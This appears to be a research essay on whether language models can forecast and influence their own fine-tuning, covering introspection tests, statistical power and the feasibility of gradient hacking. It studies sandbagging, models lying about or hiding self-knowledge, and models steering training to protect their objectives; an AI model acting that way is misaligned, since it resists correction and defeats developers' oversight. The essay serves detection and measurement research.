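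Outsiders might still learn from many earlier runs which number frequencies go with which animal. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the teachers' sequences with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. These sequences still produced between 40% and 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and between 5% and 36% in OLMo models. All forecasters should therefore get the same practice on earlier runs.

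#### A reaction in the activations

Even a clear self-advantage on this test would not prove that a model has information about its weights. The target processes the numbers with much the same weights that produced them, and this may affect its activations in a way that reveals the animal.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The researchers found that telling a teacher model to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to its activations. Training a student on the teacher's output teaches the student a similar vector. Adding a model's own vector also made that model better at predicting the numbers its teacher had produced. But adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

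The numbers therefore contain a trace that fits the model they came from. If reading them shifts the target's activations towards the right animal, the target could forecast correctly by reporting that shift. Researchers can test for this by measuring the target's activations along each animal's vector while it reads the numbers, and by asking for its favourite animal with the numbers still in the prompt. If neither test points to the right animal but the forecast is correct, self-simulation becomes a less likely explanation, though the activations could still carry the information in another form.

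Outsiders who can run the target model and steer its activations can also learn a good deal about which traits will transfer in training. Blank and colleagues added the steering vectors for 16 animals to an untrained Qwen model and measured how often it named each one. These rates correlated at 0.75 with how often trained students named the same animals. Raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs failed on both measures.

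### Thin and thick introspection

Whether these causes count as introspection depends on the definition. Comşa and Shanahan's thin definition requires only that an internal state helps cause an accurate report of it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* argues for a thick definition, which also requires that no third party could learn about the state as reliably with the same amount of computation or less.

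Both definitions are about a model's present states, but they can be extended to forecasts. For the thin one, whatever makes the target respond to training as it does must also help to cause its forecast. The five causes then come out roughly as follows:

| Cause | Thin definition | Thick definition |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from documents | Arguably yes, if the facts came from measuring the model | No, because others can read the documents |
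| Present behaviour | Yes, if the report depends on that behaviour | Only if testing the model would cost more |
| Similarity | Yes, if the model's own weights cause the forecast | No, if a sibling forecasts as well for the same cost |
| Self-simulation | Yes | Only if running the target would cost more |
| Weights or gradients | Yes | Yes, if calculating the answer would cost more |

The entry for documents makes sense because a document can work like the thermometer in the paper's fever example. The model's behaviour causes the document, which causes the report.

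Self-simulation is the hardest case. The paper says that a model is not introspecting if it only prompts itself and inspects the result, because a third party could do the same with as little computation. By that standard, even the models in *Looking Inward* might fail, since asking Llama to continue "Laos, Peru, Fiji" takes about as much computation as asking it to predict its answer. Yet the paper cites that experiment as evidence of privileged access, presumably because the outside models in it could not run the target.

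A forecast about many questions has a better chance of meeting the thick definition. Suppose researchers need 200 prompts to measure how a set of examples shifts the target's answers. If the target can predict the average shift as accurately from one prompt, a third party may have no equally accurate method that takes as little compute.

When the question is about a gradient, a third party with the weights can calculate the answer. Backpropagation takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so calculating the gradient for a 1,000-token example takes about as much computation as reading 3,000 tokens. A target that answers correctly right after reading the example has used less than that, but one that first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has used more. The paper also suggests excluding very low-level states, such as the value of one neuron. It might exclude a gradient norm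 for the same reason, though the norm would still be just as useful as a test.

### Reports after an update

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that made each copy describe its own behaviour. This could be taken as evidence that models already have access to changes in their weights.

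The adapter also worked on models trained in different ways. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models in AuditBench, which have hidden behaviours and extra training not to admit them. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method, which did not use the model's internals. This improvement is useful for auditors, but the small gap suggests that much of the information was also available without access to the internals.

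The reports depend on changes to the weights, because the same adapter produces different descriptions in different copies of the model. But the changed weights also change the activations whenever the model reads a question, and the adapter could be using those. Experiments with smaller adapters on Qwen3-14B support this explanation. An adapter that made only a very simple change to one layer achieved 68.9% of the full version's performance. Even adding a fixed vector to one layer's activations made correct reports 2.38 times as common as without an adapter.

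Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out information the model already has. They do not claim that this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense, and say future work would have to test whether it is. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives another reason for caution, citing evidence that a system with no access to a model's internal states can pass standard tests of whether it can put those states into words.

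The adapter also produces many false reports. Two of the models Shenoy and colleagues tested were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. With the adapter attached, these two models reported sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, but models with other hidden behaviours also falsely reported it in 15.8% of theirs. The original Llama, with the adapter attached, often described behaviours from the adapter's training data that it didn't have.

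Outsiders can also interpret a weight update once it exists. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares a student model's weight change with directions for different words in the base model to identify a trait the student picked up subliminally, without needing the training data. *Imprint Reader* (2026) turns new weight updates into written descriptions of what changed. To show privileged access after an update, a model would have to describe the change better than such methods can with similar resources.

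Forecasting remains a different task from reporting on a finished update, because the update being forecast does not exist yet. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* studied unintended safety changes in 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face. It used a newer kind of adapter that receives two separate inputs at each layer, the original model's output and the change fine-tuning made to it. This adapter generally gave better reports than the standard design, so having the change as a separate input seems to help, but a model forecasting its own training has no such input.

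To connect the two tasks, researchers could attach an introspection adapter to a model that hasn't yet been fine-tuned, put the training examples in its prompt, and ask how its behaviour has changed. If its answers matched the effects of later fine-tuning on those examples, reading them must have produced some of the same internal changes as training on them. That would be good evidence that self-simulation can work for training updates.

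## What a missing self-advantage would show, and whether steering training needs one

If a forecaster-by-target table shows no self-advantage, the models may have no information about their own updates that other models lack. They may also have such information but fail to use it or hide it, or the study may be too noisy to detect an advantage.

To check whether their experiment can detect a self-advantage, researchers can plant one. They would repeat the self-forecasts with a real clue in the prompt, such as the result of an earlier run of the same update with a different seed, and leave the clue out of the cross-forecasts. Models should be able to use the clue, since the frontier models in AlignmentForecastBench improved a lot after seeing results from one weaker model. If the table still shows no self-advantage, the experiment would probably have missed self-knowledge of similar value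 too.

### Knowledge that the forecasts did not reveal

Finding no self-advantage in untrained models is weak evidence that none exists, because a plain prompt may not elicit their best forecasts. Inkling's forecasts improved after Chen and colleagues trained it on earlier outcomes, so the obvious check is to train the model forecasting its own fine-tuning and the other models in the same way, then compare them again.

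Training can also fail to improve forecasts. Chen and colleagues also trained Inkling on its own written reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that had led to a good forecast, and its AUROC fell slightly, to 0.542. This was probably because Inkling rarely predicted failures. It produced acceptable reasoning for 87% of the cases where no failure emerged but only 34% of those where one did, so failures made up 12% of the training examples, about half their natural rate. Someone who had tried only this method might have concluded that training could not improve Inkling's forecasts.

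*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises the same concern about fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning may fail to bring out an ability for "more boring" reasons than sabotage, such as too few training examples. Researchers can check for a shortage of examples by training forecasters on increasing numbers of outcomes. If the self-forecaster is still improving at the largest number, the null result is provisional.

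A model might also forecast badly on purpose. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) identifies lying as the main weakness of asking models about their objectives. It proposes training a model to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. Researchers could give the target model this training and see whether its self-forecasts improve, as long as they score those forecasts against updates to the retrained model.

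Training on real outcomes is a more direct check, because it rewards accurate forecasts whatever the model would prefer to answer. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that current models would have difficulty hiding an ability during supervised fine-tuning when researchers know the right answers. Here, researchers can get those answers by running the update and measuring the result.

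If a model hid only what it knows about itself, the table might show it forecasting other models normally but doing worse on itself than its skill and its own predictability imply. An AUROC far below 0.5 would be especially suspicious, because a forecaster needs to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently. For example, reversing forecasts that score 0.30 gives 0.70. The targets' pooled score of 0.448 is too close to 0.5 to suggest such avoidance.

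### Updates with little to know, and stronger outsiders

Self-knowledge cannot help if all the models respond to the datasets in the same way. Researchers can check this by using repeated runs to estimate how much of the change is model-specific. Even if some of it is, that part may be hard to use in a forecast. The target's starting rate is a fact about that particular model, but when Chen and colleagues removed it from the decomposed forecaster, AUROC fell only from 0.797 to 0.782.

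The full table largely corrects for outsiders that are better forecasters, but not for a strong outsider that can infer the target's private information about itself from the prompt. For example, the outsider might infer from earlier fine-tuning results that the target easily becomes sycophantic. The target's self-knowledge would then be real but give it no advantage over the outsider. Removing those earlier results from every prompt would test this explanation, because a self-advantage should then appear.

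### A real advantage that the study misses

Suppose models really do forecast themselves better by 0.02 AUROC, and a study estimates this advantage with a standard error of 0.03. To be significantly above zero at the usual 5% level, the estimate has to reach 1.96 × 0.03 = 0.059. If Z is a standard normal variable, the chance of this is

P(Z > (0.059 − 0.02) / 0.03) = P(Z > 1.3) ≈ 0.10

The study will therefore miss the advantage about nine times out of ten. The estimate will be negative in about a quarter of such studies. A study whose estimate is exactly right will report a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.08, which looks like a null result. Any study that finds a significant advantage will overestimate it by a factor of almost three or more.

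A standard error of 0.03 is realistic. Chen and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.027 for their best forecaster's AUROC, which they calculated by resampling the 426 test questions individually. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because those questions come from only 27 model-dataset pairs. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

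To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02, a study needs a standard error of about 0.02 / 2.8 = 0.007, where 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84, the extra margin for 80% power. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, this takes about 18 times as much independent data as the 27 model-dataset pairs provide, or roughly 480 pairs. Asking more questions about the same 27 pairs would help very little.

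Few groups could afford that many training runs, so researchers should at least decide beforehand how large an advantage must be to matter, and report the confidence interval. An estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.03 makes an advantage above 0.06 unlikely, but it can't distinguish an advantage of 0.02 from none.

### Using general knowledge to influence training

Even a precise null result would not show that models cannot influence their own training. Sodium's LessWrong post *AI Can be "Gradient Aware" Without Doing Gradient hacking* (2024) compares the situation to human memory. People repeat things to remember them better, and this works even if they don't understand what happens in the brain. A friend could predict as well as you can that repetition would help you, so you have no self-advantage, but you can still use that knowledge to change yourself.

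Sodium calls a model *gradient aware* if it chooses its actions partly because of how it expects gradient descent to change later versions of itself. Gradient hacking is the special case in which a model does this to protect its own objective. Gradient awareness comes in degrees. A model could follow a strategy without understanding why it works, like a student who repeats things because a teacher said to, or it could be more deliberate, like a student who plans revision with special software. Sodium expects gradient-aware models to appear before models that can hack their gradients, and thinks the first examples may look harmless.

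A commenter on the post compares a model choosing which situations to learn from to a person choosing friends who will be a good influence. The person needs some idea of how friends change people, but an outsider may have that too.

Benchmark results suggest that such general knowledge can be quite accurate. The decomposed forecaster had an AUROC of 0.782 even without the target's starting rate, when it used nothing specific to the target. If models could forecast their own updates that well by reading the data, they would know a good deal about what training was likely to do to them. The table would still show no self-advantage, because every other model could do the same, so a null result offers little reassurance when accuracy is high.

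A model may not even need a forecast to influence its training. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* speculates that Opus shaped its training mostly by intuition, without clearly understanding how.

However, a model can use what it knows to influence its training only if its behaviour affects that training. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, developers choose the examples in advance, so the model's outputs can't change them. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, so what it does affects what it learns.

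There is little evidence that models deliberately steer their own training. In the comments on *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, one person says gradient hacking is well established as possible in reinforcement learning. Another replied that they had not seen a source for this and had little success the one time they tried to produce it. The first then explained that "possible" did not mean current models could necessarily do it. The case for gradient awareness currently rests mainly on analogy. The weaker claim, that this kind of steering would not require self-knowledge, still seems right to me as a matter of logic.

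### Why fine control would need more

Predicting the direction of a change is much easier than predicting its size. Suppose a dataset raises a certain tendency by 4 percentage points in the average model, with a standard deviation of 3 points between models. A forecaster with only this information can predict an increase for any model and be right about 91% of the time. If it has to predict the change to within one point, its best guess is 4, and it will be right only about 26% of the time. A forecaster also given how the particular model differs from the average, so that only seed noise of half a point remains, will be right to within one point about 95% of the time.

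A model that tried to control exactly how training changed its weights would need the second kind of forecast, probably for every step. The relevant quantity is the inner product of two gradients, which depends on the model's current weights, so general knowledge gives only a rough idea of it.

The published obstacles to gradient hacking suggest that the task is harder still. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists several properties of gradient descent that leave a model little ability to steer its training. Training updates all the weights at once, each according to its own effect on the loss, so no part of the network that affects the loss is exempt. Each update also depends only on the immediate slope of the loss, so a large loss further away does not affect it.

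*Thoughts on gradient hacking* adds that if a model keeps performing worse to resist a change, training will push against the resistance itself and may also weaken the model's ability to notice what training is doing to it. The model could therefore lose self-knowledge used in this way among the first things. According to *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*, Hubinger no longer endorses his early example, in which a model fails badly whenever its aim has changed.

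People who can set every weight by hand have not managed it either. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes a discussion in which members of the open research group tried to construct an example. They found neither a good one nor a proof that none exists. The Conjecture post describes failed attempts with toy models, though its author says the failure may reflect a lack of creativity. These attempts suggest that knowing the weights is not enough, since the people designing the networks knew all of them.

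The obstacles apply mainly to supervised learning on fixed data, as Conjecture acknowledges, and practical training departs from ideal gradient descent in several ways. The obstacles are good reasons to doubt that a model could protect a particular trait by finely controlling its weights, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could influence its training in a general direction when its own outputs become the training data.

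A model might not need a self-advantage even for fine control over its training. If it calculated its gradients from its weight files, an outsider with the same files could forecast just as well.

### Reporting accuracy and self-advantage separately

Because the two measures answer different questions, a single number can mislead. Here are four invented results, with average AUROC as the score:

| Self-forecasts | Cross-forecasts | Self-advantage | Likely interpretation |
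|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | General knowledge predicts the updates well |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | General knowledge predicts much, and models know something more about themselves |
| 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.06 | Models know something about themselves, but too little for reliable forecasts |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 | Models can barely forecast these updates at all |

The models forecast their own updates far more accurately in the first result than in the third, although the third would look more worrying to someone who saw only the self-advantage. Accuracy matters more to a developer who wants to know how well models can anticipate their training, while the self-advantage matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether models have privileged access.

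The kind of update matters for both measures. A model may need only general knowledge to predict broad changes in behaviour accurately. If it could accurately predict how single examples will change a probe, it would be closer to having the information that fine control needs, especially if other models could not match its accuracy.

Neither measure shows that a model can influence its training. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the outcomes of small training runs well but had no way to affect them. Good forecasting also doesn't show that a model wants to influence anything. The most accurate forecaster in AlignmentForecastBench relies on a logistic regression, which cannot want anything. Researchers need to study a model's behaviour to find out whether it would act on its predictions, for example by testing whether it acts differently when it believes that developers will train it on its answers.
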